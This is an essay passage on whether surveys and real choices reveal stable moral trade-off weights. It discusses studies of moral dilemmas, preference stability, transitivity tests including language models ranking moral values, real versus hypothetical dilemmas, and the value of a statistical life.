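All three give the same answers to the standard type of dilemma (second row). Process dissociation can distinguish Anna from the others, but it would score Clara and Ben as equally respectful of the rule. In the additional dilemmas, Clara acts 60% of the time regardless of the norm or the consequences, so her refusals to kill don't depend on a rule against killing.

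*More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction* reports a difference of this kind between people with an Internet addiction and a control group. Sensitivity to norms was 0.197 in the addiction group and 0.364 in the control group, but sensitivity to consequences did not differ significantly. In standard dilemmas, the lower sensitivity to norms alone would have made the addiction group look more utilitarian. The parameters for consequences and norms also seem to describe fairly lasting differences between people. Gawronski and Ng report correlations of 0.81 and 0.84 between measurements a month apart, though only 0.41 for the preference for inaction.

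Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin objected that participants may not read the dilemmas as the researchers intend. Participants may disagree with the researchers about whether acting does more good than harm, or about which norm applies. Someone who cares about consequences but assesses them differently would then appear not to care about them. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* describes how Gawronski and colleagues replied by reanalysing eight of their earlier studies. They checked whether people acted more often when the benefits were supposed to be greater, and when the norm was supposed to require action. Five of the six basic scenarios generally passed. In the sixth, about an abduction, changing the norm made no significant difference in any of the eight studies.

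The reanalysis shows that the average participant responded to the changes as intended, but individual participants may not have. In the hospital example, the researchers assume that killing the student to prevent stomach cramps does more harm than good, but the description omits how many people would get cramps. Someone who thinks that enough small harms outweigh a death could approve of killing her for the greater good, and the model would count this answer as indifference to consequences.

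Even if the dilemmas were perfectly clear, the parameters would not correspond to moral theories. Someone with a high N may believe that certain acts are wrong in themselves, or may be a rule consequentialist, who follows norms because the general practice of following them has the best results. Someone with a high C may still be a deontologist who lets numbers count where no constraint is at stake.

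### Philosophers at a yellow light

Most people never adopt a moral theory, so differences in theory should be easiest to see among philosophers. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) surveyed people with at least a master's degree in philosophy and analysed 274 responses. Participants read short stories about everyday driving and rated from 1 to 10 how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was. In one story, a parent who is late for the school run reaches a yellow light. The researchers varied what they call the agent (a caring or abusive parent), the deed (stopping or speeding up) and the consequence (the child gets to school on time or misses school because of a minor accident).

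The agent, the deed and the consequence all affected the ratings. Across the two stories in the survey, obeying the traffic rules raised the rating by 2.73 points on average, and a good outcome raised it by 1.08. The researchers had expected virtue ethicists to give the most weight to the agent, deontologists to the deed, and utilitarians to the consequence, but they found no significant differences of this kind. Judgements varied more within each group than between the groups, and the researchers suggest that philosophers share intuitions about traffic whatever theory they hold.

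If that is right, people with quite different theories can produce the same weights. But the survey is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the groups being compared may not have held distinct theories, which could explain why their judgements did not differ. The researchers inferred participants' theories from their ratings of 11 statements about what matters in moral judgement, such as people's intentions, duties or happiness. A statistical procedure used these ratings to sort the participants into three clusters. The 159 people in the "virtue ethics" cluster tended to agree with all the statements. They agreed more strongly with the deontological statements than the 37 "deontologists" did (5.47 against 5.15 on a seven-point scale), and more strongly with the utilitarian statements than the 78 "utilitarians" did (5.93 against 5.53).

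The statements also had modest reliability, and the model explained very little of the variation in ratings of the other story, about driving a cat to an animal hospital. The result was the same when the researchers analysed only the yellow-light story, which the model fit much better. But a utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist can easily agree that an abusive parent who races through a junction and has an accident has behaved badly, so a story on which the theories disagree would be a harder test.

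By contrast, an earlier study, *Deciphering moral intuition* (Dubljević, Sattler and Racine, 2018), found that people's moral preferences partly affected how much weight they gave to the agent and the consequence. It used a longer version of the same list of statements and included a story about a hijacked plane. Theoretical leanings may make more difference when lives are at stake, but the studies also differed in their participants and stories, so we cannot tell what caused the results to differ.

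### Altered cases and stated reasons

To investigate which theory lies behind a set of choices, researchers can change one detail of a case and see whether the answer changes. In the second study by Kahane and colleagues, participants were more likely to approve of sacrificing someone when the sacrifice would also save their own lives. *Sidetracked by trolleys* cites other studies in which the answers depended on whether the people involved were foreigners or compatriots, and strangers or relatives. A utilitarian principle gives no basis for such exceptions when the effects on welfare are the same. People who make them are either not applying the principle or applying it inconsistently. We cannot tell which from the choices alone, because a sincere utilitarian may also give in to favouritism.

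The same method can clarify what a trade-off weight stands for. Suppose a respondent counts the death of a pedestrian who crosses on red for less than other deaths. We could ask about a child too young to understand the signal. A respondent who thinks lawbreakers give up a claim to protection can make an exception for the child, but so might one who only wants to discourage dangerous behaviour, since a small child will not be discouraged. To separate these two reasons, we would need another case, such as an adult who crosses on red and whose death cannot deter anyone because nobody will ever hear about it.

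When theories agree on every case, we can only find out which one people hold by asking for their reasons, and their answers are not always reliable. Kahane and colleagues point to evidence that people often cannot identify the factors that affect their moral judgements. They add that the general principles people endorse may not match their judgements about particular cases. For example, many people like the idea of promoting everyone's happiness until they learn that it could require killing a patient for his organs. People who agree with utilitarian principles in the abstract also do not tend to reject deontological ones.

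Asking people for reasons can also change their choices, as *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports. Reflection may have brought out a commitment that participants already had. Or it may have led them to prefer whichever answer was easier to justify, and "killing is wrong" is easier to state than a calculation. In that second case, their reasons would explain the new choice but not the one they would have made without being asked for reasons.

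A harder question is what a person would do if they lost confidence in one of their reasons. Suppose two people have reached the same verdict in every case so far, and both refuse to kill the visitor. One refuses because they think people are inviolable, and should be willing to reconsider if a philosopher convinces them that nobody has this status. The other refuses because they think killings are extremely bad events, so the philosopher's argument gives them no need to reconsider. Many people will have no answer to this question, because they have never connected their verdicts to one reason rather than another. There may be no fact about which of the remaining theories these people hold.

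## Do the weights survive a change in how the question is put?

People can have firm moral priorities without having a theory that explains them. But firm priorities should not depend on morally irrelevant details of the question, such as which patient appears on the left of the screen or whether respondents answer with a number or a choice. If a trade-off weight changes with these details, it partly reflects the survey's design.

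Some changes to a question make a moral difference. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, participants judged 21 versions of a war dilemma in which sacrificing civilians would save soldiers. They judged each version twice, once with both groups unwilling and once with either the civilians or the soldiers willing. As the researchers predicted, participants sacrificed at least as many civilians when the civilians were willing as when neither group was, and no more when the soldiers were willing. Someone who cares about consent ought to change their answers in this way, so the shift is not a sign of instability. A shift is worrying when it is caused by a change that nobody would give as a reason for answering differently.

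### Matching and choosing

Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, asked 1,007 people at Swedish universities to imagine a job that involved comparing medical projects. The two projects in each pair differed in one respect, such as whether they treated women or men, and one number was missing. Participants filled in the number that would make the projects equally attractive. At least a month later, 150 of them chose between projects they had matched themselves. The instructions encouraged anyone who found both equally attractive to toss a coin or throw a die. In a second study, 435 Americans did the matching and the choosing in one sitting.

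If participants had followed that advice, their choices would have split about evenly. The table shows how participants who had given both groups of patients the same value actually chose.

| Patients differ in | Valued equally when matching (Sweden, US) | Choices of those who had valued them equally (Sweden, US) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 88%, 95% | Women: 84%, 82% |
| Nationality | 76%, 81% | Compatriots: 94%, 90% |
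| Age | 31%, 57% | Children: 82%, 88% |
| Living now or in the future | 19%, 15% | Existing patients: 100%, 98% |

A researcher who had only the matches would give the patients' sex a weight of about zero. But of the Americans who had valued men and women equally, 337 chose the project for women and 72 chose the project for men. A logit model fitted to those choices would put the women's project ahead by ln(337/72), or about 1.5 in log-odds, which is not a small preference.

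The two answers need not conflict. Someone may believe that men and women count the same, and use sex only to break ties. The choices of people who had already given one group extra value are harder to explain. Suppose a participant matches 100 children with 150 adults. The extra 50 adults should exactly offset the greater value given to children. Yet among participants who had valued children more highly, 73% of the Swedes and 83% of the Americans chose the project that treated fewer patients, all of them children. Tie-breaking could explain this too, but only if the participants regarded their own matches as exact ties.

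Psychologists call this pattern the prominence effect. It first appeared in a 1975 study in which Paul Slovic asked people how many home runs one baseball player would need to be as valuable as another with a lower batting average. When the same people later chose between the players they had matched, they tended to pick the one with the higher average. The usual explanation is that people need to justify a choice, so they give more weight to the feature that is easiest to defend. Saving the children may be easier to defend than saving 50 more people.

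Some of the matching answers are probably mistakes, however. On a practice question with a clearly better project, 10% of the Swedes and 12% of the Americans gave a number that implied the worse one was more valuable. Layout also affected the choices in Sweden, where 61% of participants chose the first of two identical projects. But the American study shuffled the order, and most of the results were the same. The main exception was for patients who would certainly die without treatment. The Swedes valued them less than other patients when matching but favoured them when choosing, whereas the Americans' choices were nearly even.

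### The same patients on ten days

People sometimes change their answers even when the format stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions came back in every session, with the patients sometimes swapped left to right and their features in a different order. The researchers designed three of these to be easy and three to be controversial. The results cover 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. In the second study, the patients had more features and each repeated question appeared twice per session.

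Stability was measured by how often a participant chose the patient they picked most often for a given question, so it cannot fall below 50%. In the second study it averaged above 99% for easy questions and between 86% and 88% for controversial ones. We can calculate from these averages and the spread between participants that two answers by the same person to the same controversial question differed about one time in five. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six questions the same way every time. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which between 8% and 20% of participants reversed their judgement of whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

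Carelessness does not seem to explain the instability. Participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for one of the questions). They also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Answers were less stable when the decision was close. The researchers estimated a weight vector for each participant and used it to calculate the difference between the two patients' totals. This difference had a correlation of 0.43 with the stability of answers to the controversial questions.

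A logit model predicts this pattern, so a defender of the weights can welcome the result. But it is a problem for the rates of exchange, because answers are least stable where two options are evenly matched, and each rate marks such a point. The stable answers are less informative about rates, because in two of the three easy questions one patient was at least as good as the other on every feature. A respondent needed to know only that more years of life count in a patient's favour, not how much they count relative to years spent waiting.

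To see whether the weights themselves had changed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, the predictions of simple linear models matched for 82.7% of pairs when the models came from one person on two days, and for 77.7% when they came from two different people. One session provides too few answers to pin a model down, so two models of the same person can differ even if that person's weights have not changed. The researchers tested this with an invented participant who always gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer and used other features only to break ties. The predictions of this participant's models matched for only 89.3% of pairs.

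Most of the disagreement between a person's daily models may therefore come from sparse data, which leaves about seven percentage points unexplained. The rest could come from changing priorities or from occasional mistakes by a person whose weights never changed. The gap between different people is also larger than it looks, because the models compared across people used answers from all sessions and so had less sampling error.

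### Philosophers and the order of cases

Kidney allocation is unfamiliar to most people, and we might expect steadier judgements from those who have thought hard about a question. Some philosophers have used this expectation to defend their reliance on intuitions about cases. They argue that evidence that lay people's intuitions are unreliable does not show that experts' intuitions are unreliable too. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes this argument, which is known as the expertise defence.

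Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers and two comparison groups on cases about the distinction between acts and omissions, moral luck (the idea that blame can depend on results outside a person's control), and the doctrine of double effect (the idea that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even when causing it as a means would be wrong). The order of the cases affected judgements about equally in all three groups. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

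In a later experiment, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited academics with graduate degrees in philosophy or in other fields. Some judged whether to divert a runaway trolley onto one person before judging a case like the footbridge dilemma, while others saw the cases in the opposite order. Participants also chose between public health programmes described in terms of either lives saved or deaths. Philosophers were no less sensitive to order and wording than the other academics. Making participants wait and consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce these effects, nor did already having a stable opinion on the issue.

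These results complicate the idea of asking people to review their own weights and say which they would stand by. If someone endorses a principle only because of the case they read first, their endorsement is weak evidence of commitment, even after reflection. But a short enforced pause allows only modest reflection. A better test would show people the cases in both orders, along with the different answers they lead to, and then ask which answer they would keep.

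### What any ranking requires

A person may be unsure about rates of exchange but still rank moral considerations consistently. A ranking must at least be transitive: if x is at least as bad as y, and y at least as bad as z, then x is at least as bad as z. Suppose someone compares three acts: a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike, a man stops his wife from leaving the house, and a boy sets traps for cats. They judge the professor's act worse than the husband's, the husband's worse than the boy's, and the boy's worse than the professor's. No weighted sum can represent this cycle if each act has the same total in every comparison.

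Because people waver, a single cycle might be a slip, so researchers test choice probabilities instead. The most lenient standard, the weak utility model, requires one ranking that the person follows at least half the time in every pair. A stricter version requires at least 90%. The random utility model instead allows a person to have several rankings and draw on a different one each time. It still limits the choices, because anyone who ranks x above y and y above z at a given moment must also rank x above z. In symbols:

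P(x over z) ≥ P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1

If someone chooses x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, they must choose x over z at least 80% of the time.

A person who switches between several consistent rankings can appear to have no consistent ranking at all. Suppose someone uses the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, each ordered from best to worst, equally often. They will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x two-thirds of the time each. Their usual choices form a cycle, even though they followed a consistent ranking at every moment.

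*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) applied all three tests to the moral judgements of 28 people. Everyone's choices were consistent with a single ranking applied with errors, and also with a mixture of rankings. The strict version of the single-ranking model, which allows few errors, performed poorly. A statistical comparison of the models favoured the mixture.

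This is some evidence of order in moral choices, but the sample is small, and a ranking contains much less information than a weight vector. A ranking can show that someone considers cruelty worse than disloyalty, but not how many acts of disloyalty would be as bad as one act of cruelty. If the mixture is the right model, attributing one set of priorities to a person who moves between several can also be misleading.

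### Tidy averages of untidy answers

Language models make a useful comparison because researchers can read their choice probabilities directly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two one-sentence situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles in both orders, using six sets of situations that ranged from severe to mild. Across the five models, this produced 60 complete sets of choices.

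Of these 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking, but only eight fitted one at the 90% level, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Thirteen fitted a mixture of rankings. Reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the way the choices violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

The 36 successes are impressive because a model with random preferences would hardly ever pass. Only 0.24% of the possible patterns of preference among seven options are transitive. But a model can also pass for a reason that has nothing to do with morality. If it always chose the first situation, and the researcher listed the principles in a fixed sequence, its choices would form a perfect ranking. Swapping the order within each pair would then reverse the ranking. In one set from Grok, the swap reversed the ranking almost exactly.

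When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all twelve sets, the disorder nearly disappeared. Four of the five models then fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. But averaging can create a ranking that did not exist before, as this invented example shows.

| | x worse than y | y worse than z | x worse than z | Usual judgements |
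|---|---|---|---|---|
| One presentation | 90% | 90% | 40% | Cycle |
| Reversed presentation | 40% | 40% | 80% | Cycle |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 60% | x, then y, then z |

Neither presentation produced the ranking in the last row. Wasson and colleagues call such a result an aggregation artifact. The reverse is also possible, because averaging two orderly sets can produce a cycle.

The averaged rankings may reflect how bad the particular examples were, and not how the models rank the principles. Averaging over both presentations is a standard way to remove a bias towards the first option, and it would plausibly leave the model's real ranking if that bias were the only problem with the individual sets. But the average also depends on which situations the researchers used. In every set, the human raters who had originally scored the situations considered the violation of physical care worse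 than the violation of loyalty. When their scores are averaged by principle, violations of physical care and sanctity are rated worst, at about 3.1 on a five-point scale, and violations of authority and loyalty mildest, at 2.5 and 2.1. The same pairs of principles take the top two and bottom two places in the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2 and Gemini.

The comparison with people also needs care, because researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from a limited number of answers and allow for sampling error, whereas they can judge a language model by its exact probabilities. Wasson and colleagues also put the models at a disadvantage by switching off reasoning, because their method requires an immediate answer. They leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more consistent.

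### People who see no right answer

Some respondents may have no preference to report, although the discussion so far has treated every answer as a preference, however unstable. In the American study by Erlandsson and colleagues, participants could write zero if they thought no number would make two projects equally attractive. They rarely did so when comparing men with women (0.9%), but 13.8% did when comparing existing with future patients. Some may have been unwilling to trade off a value, while others may have found the comparison meaningless. The analysis of choices excluded them, and most choice experiments would not have identified them.

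When respondents must choose, the undecided ones affect the weights. Suppose 70 of 100 respondents have a settled view about two patients, and 90% of those 70 choose patient A. The other 30 see no right answer and pick at random. Patient A then gets 63 + 15 = 78 choices, and the estimated difference between the patients' totals falls from ln(90/10), or 2.2, to ln(78/22), or 1.3. If indecision were equally common in all questions, it would act much like a change of scale. But if people hesitate mainly when a patient has children, the weight on children will shrink relative to the others. We would then conclude that children matter less to people, when the presence of children actually makes the decision harder.

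Flanigan and Si simulated people with several strong priorities who had to answer even when those priorities conflicted. In these cases, they answered at random, with a fixed bias, or by following one priority regardless of the rest. The preferences inferred from these forced answers were badly wrong on some measures and slightly wrong on others. Letting the simulated people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately. A report of indecision is informative because it shows that the person's priorities conflict or that the person is indifferent between the options.

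Real people use such an option when they get one. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models on kidney-allocation questions that allowed respondents to flip a coin. People chose the coin in nearly all the scenarios, and the models, which date from 2024 and 2025, hardly ever did. The models still rarely expressed indecision when the option was reworded to say that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that they are too similar, or that more information is needed. Offering people a choice of wordings like these could distinguish between their reasons for choosing the coin, such as finding the two patients equally deserving or thinking that nobody should judge who deserves a kidney.

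Training the models on the answers of 132 people made them choose the coin flip more often, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. Even a decision tree fitted only to these data predicted 77.6% of answers when people had to choose, but 64.4% when they could also flip a coin. Three options are harder to predict than two, which explains some of the drop. But the comparison suggests that forced choice can also make people's judgements look more regular than they are.

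### Is there a settled value to find?

Unstable answers have two general explanations. People may have settled values that surveys measure with error, just as a bathroom scale can show slightly different weights for someone whose weight has not changed. Or people may construct their preferences when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent. On this view, the participant had no rate of exchange between children and adults until the researcher asked for one. Early work on the prominence effect led psychologists to doubt the common assumption that people have stable values.

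Measurement error fits the results of the kidney study well. Participants changed their answers most when the options were close, and nearly always gave the same answer to the easy questions. Measurement error also fits the finding that 28 people all passed the lenient tests of transitivity. *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a blog post, argues that we should routinely attribute apparent cycles to error, because our moral perception is too blurred to distinguish a real cycle from a mistake. This may be sensible for policy analysis, but it would stop us from ever discovering that a person's values do not form a ranking.

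The idea that people construct their values as they answer better explains why matching and choosing give different results. Random errors would push people towards men about as often as towards women, but more than four-fifths of the choices went to women. Someone who believes in settled values can reply that the errors may be systematic because one of the two methods is biased. Perhaps people match men and women equally because equality is the respectable answer, or forced choice exaggerates a trivial preference. But then we need a reason, beyond the answers themselves, to trust one method over the other.

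A person may also hold some moral views before the survey and form others while answering it. For example, someone can firmly believe that a longer life counts in a patient's favour, but decide only when asked how many years make up for two more years of waiting. The directions of the weights would then reflect views the person already held, but their sizes would be a product of the survey.

Repeating the questions could help separate the explanations. With more questions, a person's average answers in the different formats should approach the same rate if the problem is random error, but will settle at different rates if people construct their preferences to suit the format. Someone who contradicts themselves as often within an hour as from week to week is probably making slips. If their answers are steady within each session but differ between sessions, something about their view has changed.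 The second kidney study repeated questions both within and between sessions, so it was suited to this comparison.

Researchers could also make one of two matched options slightly better. If the participant who matched 100 children with 150 adults then chose the children only to break the tie, adding one more adult should reverse the choice. If the match was slightly inaccurate, a few more adults should be enough. But the participant might keep choosing the children over 200 or 300 adults and still insist, when asked for a number, that 150 is right. The researcher could then show the participant both answers and ask which one is mistaken. A participant who corrects the same answer regardless of which came first probably had a view all along, while one who always defends the latest answer probably did not.

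## Do real choices reveal moral values better than hypothetical ones?

When someone answers differently in two survey formats, their real decisions seem like a good way to find out which answer they mean. Many economists have trusted what people choose (revealed preferences) more than what people say they would choose (stated preferences). Psychologists have tested how far the two differ on moral questions by giving people the same dilemma as a hypothetical on paper and as a real choice in the laboratory.

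### Shocks on paper and in the laboratory

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn and colleagues (2018) built a version of the trolley problem with mice. Students at Ghent University entered a room with an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. An experimenter told them that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another group read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button, while 34% of the 83 who read the description said they would not press it.

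In the logit model, the log-odds of pressing the button were ln(66/34), or 0.66, on paper and ln(84/16), or 1.66, in the laboratory. A single dilemma can't show whether the students in the laboratory cared more about sparing the larger group, or had the same preference as those who answered on paper and acted on it more consistently. More consistent choices correspond to a larger scale in the model, and a scale 2.5 times as large would turn 66% into 84% with no change in preference.

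All the students had also rated ten ordinary hypothetical dilemmas. Those who approved more of sacrificing one to save several were more likely to press the imaginary button, and the odds rose by a factor of 2.14 with each additional point of approval. For the real button the factor was 1.35, which was not statistically significant. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that responses to hypothetical dilemmas predict little about actual behaviour.

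That conclusion was too strong, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ. The psychologists Evans and Brandt tested the difference directly and found it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted the point and added that their study was far too small for this test. Calculated from the published statistics, the 95% interval for the real button is roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14.

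It is also unclear how real the choice seemed to the students. Only 12 were certain that no shock would come, but the students as a whole were on average 55% sure of it. Bostyn and colleagues reply that most students felt very uncomfortable, and that the results were the same when they excluded the most sceptical. Still, someone who thinks the shock is probably fake faces a choice between a real dilemma and an imagined one.

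FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, found a much larger gap when participants could gain from the harm. In the real task, each participant received £20 and made 20 decisions, each time choosing how much of £1 to spend to weaken or prevent a painful shock to another person. They had met this person, and after each decision they watched the person's hand on recorded video that they believed was live. At the end, they could multiply their remaining money by up to ten. The 20 people who did the real task kept £12.52 on average, while the 26 who only read a short description and said what they would do would have kept £1.53. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted that participants would keep less money when the shocks were real.

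FeldmanHall and colleagues also tested more detailed versions of the hypothetical task. In the most detailed one, participants met the other person, felt a sample shock and went through all 20 decisions, and only the money and the shocks to the other person were imaginary. They kept about as much money as participants in the real task. This suggests that much of the original gap between real and hypothetical choices came from the lack of detail in the hypothetical version, not from the lack of real consequences. The gap is therefore weaker evidence that people's real values are more selfish than the ones they profess. However, the group had only 15 members, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

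The real task also does not show what participants thought they ought to do. FeldmanHall and colleagues report how responsible participants felt for the shocks, but not whether they believed they had chosen rightly. Someone who keeps £12 may think another person's pain matters less than the money, or may have given in to temptation while thinking they should have paid.

### Predicting, judging and acting

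Real stakes do not always move people's choices in the same direction. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, a commentary on the mouse study, Colman, Gold and Pulford describe their earlier experiment involving meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants could click a switch to save five children from losing a meal, but one other child would lose a meal instead. When the meals were real, 80% of British and 49% of Chinese participants clicked, compared with 91% and 73% who said they would when the meals were imaginary.

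Bostyn and Roets answer that the children would not have had these meals without the experiment, were far away, and would miss the meals only weeks later. These are reasonable explanations for the opposite result. They also mean that nobody can correct survey weights with a single factor for "reality", because even the direction of the correction depends on the case.

Colman and colleagues also object that the students who read about the mice were asked "Would you press the button?", so they were predicting their own behavior. This second objection matters more for whether choices reveal moral values. If the students predicted wrongly, they lacked self-knowledge, but they may have had the same view of what is right as the students who faced the cages.

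Other studies support the distinction between judging and acting. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 240 people 24 dilemmas and asked some whether an act was acceptable and others whether they would do it. A close relationship with the potential victim influenced what people said they would do more than what they called acceptable. A father might say that he would save his son instead of five strangers and still call it wrong. In another experiment with the Ugandan meals, participants were more likely to approve of clicking a switch than of dragging the single child's photo into the path of the threat, but their actions in the two versions did not differ significantly.

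A researcher who wants to know what people consider right may therefore learn more from asking "Is it acceptable?" than from watching them act, because love and fear also affect actions. But the setting can also influence moral judgements. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) staged some of their scenarios in the laboratory, with quiz participants who could lose their winnings. According to the later commentary, people judged the real decisions differently from the hypothetical ones.

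Larger studies have since found that hypothetical answers do predict conduct to some extent. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful shock or give it to a third person instead, and this time the shocks were real. According to the abstract, answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately" predicted these choices, though Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest".

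In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) asked 301 participants to choose which of other people's one-dollar bonuses an imaginary trolley would destroy. All of them had answered hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier, and those who had consistently chosen the smaller loss then were more likely to do so again. The preference lasted for years, but the principle was easy to follow because the losses were small and fell on other people.

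The participants in the shock study made their choice twice, and about a third changed it the second time, mostly to spread the pain fairly. The number of people who would be shocked under each option was the same in both rounds, so a model that weighs only that number would treat the change as noise. When Bostyn and his colleagues asked for reasons, some of the answers did not fit the usual labels. One participant thought the pair were better off because they had each other, and another wanted to leave the outcome to fate. Even though the pain was real, the researchers needed the participants' explanations to learn what they were trying to do.

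### A price for a small risk

Governments use revealed preferences about death on a far larger scale than any laboratory does. When officials decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, they often multiply the number of deaths it should prevent by the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate this value mainly from wages. Suppose that workers in a dangerous job earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers in a safer job, and that their risk of dying at work is higher by 1 in 10,000 a year. Then:

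Value of a statistical life = extra pay ÷ extra risk = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

If 10,000 workers take the dangerous job, we should expect one more death a year, and together they receive $10 million for the risk, though none of them has agreed to die for that sum. The life is called "statistical" because nobody knows in advance who will die.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in its March 2026 version, sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department values injuries as fractions of a death. *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, lists the fractions in the second column below. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

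| Injury | Fraction of a death | Value if a death counts as $14.2 million | Number equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 333 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | 21 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million | 9.5 |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million | 3.8 |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million | 1.7 |
| Fatal | 1 | $14.2 million | 1 |

This is an official weight vector. FMCSA calculates the total cost of a crash by adding medical bills, lost work, damaged property and delays to the sums in the third column.

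Only part of the vector comes from revealed preferences. The US Department of Transportation (2011) explained in earlier guidance that research could not produce a credible value for preventing every kind of injury, so it used ratings of how much each injury reduces the quality of a person's remaining life. Wages set the value of a death, and these ratings set the value of each injury as a fraction of it. The conclusion that 334 minor injuries are worse than one death comes from adding up those fractions, not from any worker's choice, and anyone who thinks that minor harms cannot add up to a death will reject it.

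In January 2026 another American agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), stopped using such values in part of its work. It will no longer give a monetary value to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two pollutants linked to premature death, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The EPA argued that its past estimates had given the public "false precision and confidence". In a statement quoted by Health Policy Watch, it said it would keep quantifying emissions until it was confident enough in the modelling to attach monetary values again.

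W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method more than four decades ago, called the use of a zero value for expected lives saved unprecedented (Carrier Management, 2026). The EPA replied, in a statement quoted by The Republic, that not monetizing health effects does not mean not valuing them. Viscusi is right about the arithmetic, since a benefit without a monetary value adds nothing to a total in dollars. But officials can consider deaths outside that total, so the missing number does not prove that they are indifferent to those deaths. Whether they still adopt expensive rules to prevent deaths would be better evidence.

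### Whose risk, and whose money?

The value of a statistical life is hard to read as a moral commitment of the population whose wages produced it, because it depends on income. A worker with little money may accept the extra risk for $200 a year, while a well-paid engineer may want $3,000. The method then gives $2 million for the worker and $30 million for the engineer, but few people would conclude that the engineer's death is 15 times as bad. The department's table has a single figure for each year, whoever is at risk, but that equality comes from the department rather than the wages. The department also attributes the 56% increase since 2012 entirely to changes in prices and real incomes, so the increase doesn't show that Americans care more about each other's lives.

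Wages also depend on what workers know and what alternatives they have. Suppose a roofer accepts an extra $1,000 for a risk of death that he believes is 1 in 20,000 but is really 1 in 10,000. Based on his belief, he has asked for $20 million per expected death, but an economist who uses the true risk will calculate $10 million. If the roofing company is the only employer in town, he may take the job for no extra pay, which would imply a value of zero even if he is very afraid of falling.

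Even a rich and well-informed worker only sets a price on a risk to himself. That is a prudential judgement, one about his own good. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that safety affects many private decisions, such as choosing a job, and that government pursues the same benefits when it invests or regulates. But a person may do things to himself that he may not do to others. Someone who rides a motorcycle to save an hour a week has not agreed to let a factory expose his family to the same risk whenever that saves the owner enough money. The worker receives the $1,000 for taking his risk, whereas the factory's neighbours may receive nothing for theirs.

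In *Trying to Value a Life* (1978), the philosopher and economist John Broome raised the deeper objection that cost-benefit analysis puts a finite value on a death only because we don't know who will die. A project usually passes if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off. For example, a tunnel might bring $12 million in benefits but kill one of the 10,000 people who live nearby. If none of them knows who will die, each may accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk, and the project passes because the compensation comes to $10 million. But if somebody opens a sealed envelope containing the victim's name, the victim will probably refuse any sum of money, and the project fails, even though the tunnel and the death are the same. Broome concluded that not knowing who will die doesn't justify a finite value when we know that someone will.

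Defenders of the method can reply that people always have to decide with the information they have. If everyone near the tunnel shares in its benefits and would accept the risk beforehand, building it seems fair to each of them. Broome's test would also be impractical, because almost any large construction project will probably kill someone. The test gives no guidance if a different person will die without the tunnel, since no sum would compensate that person for not building it.

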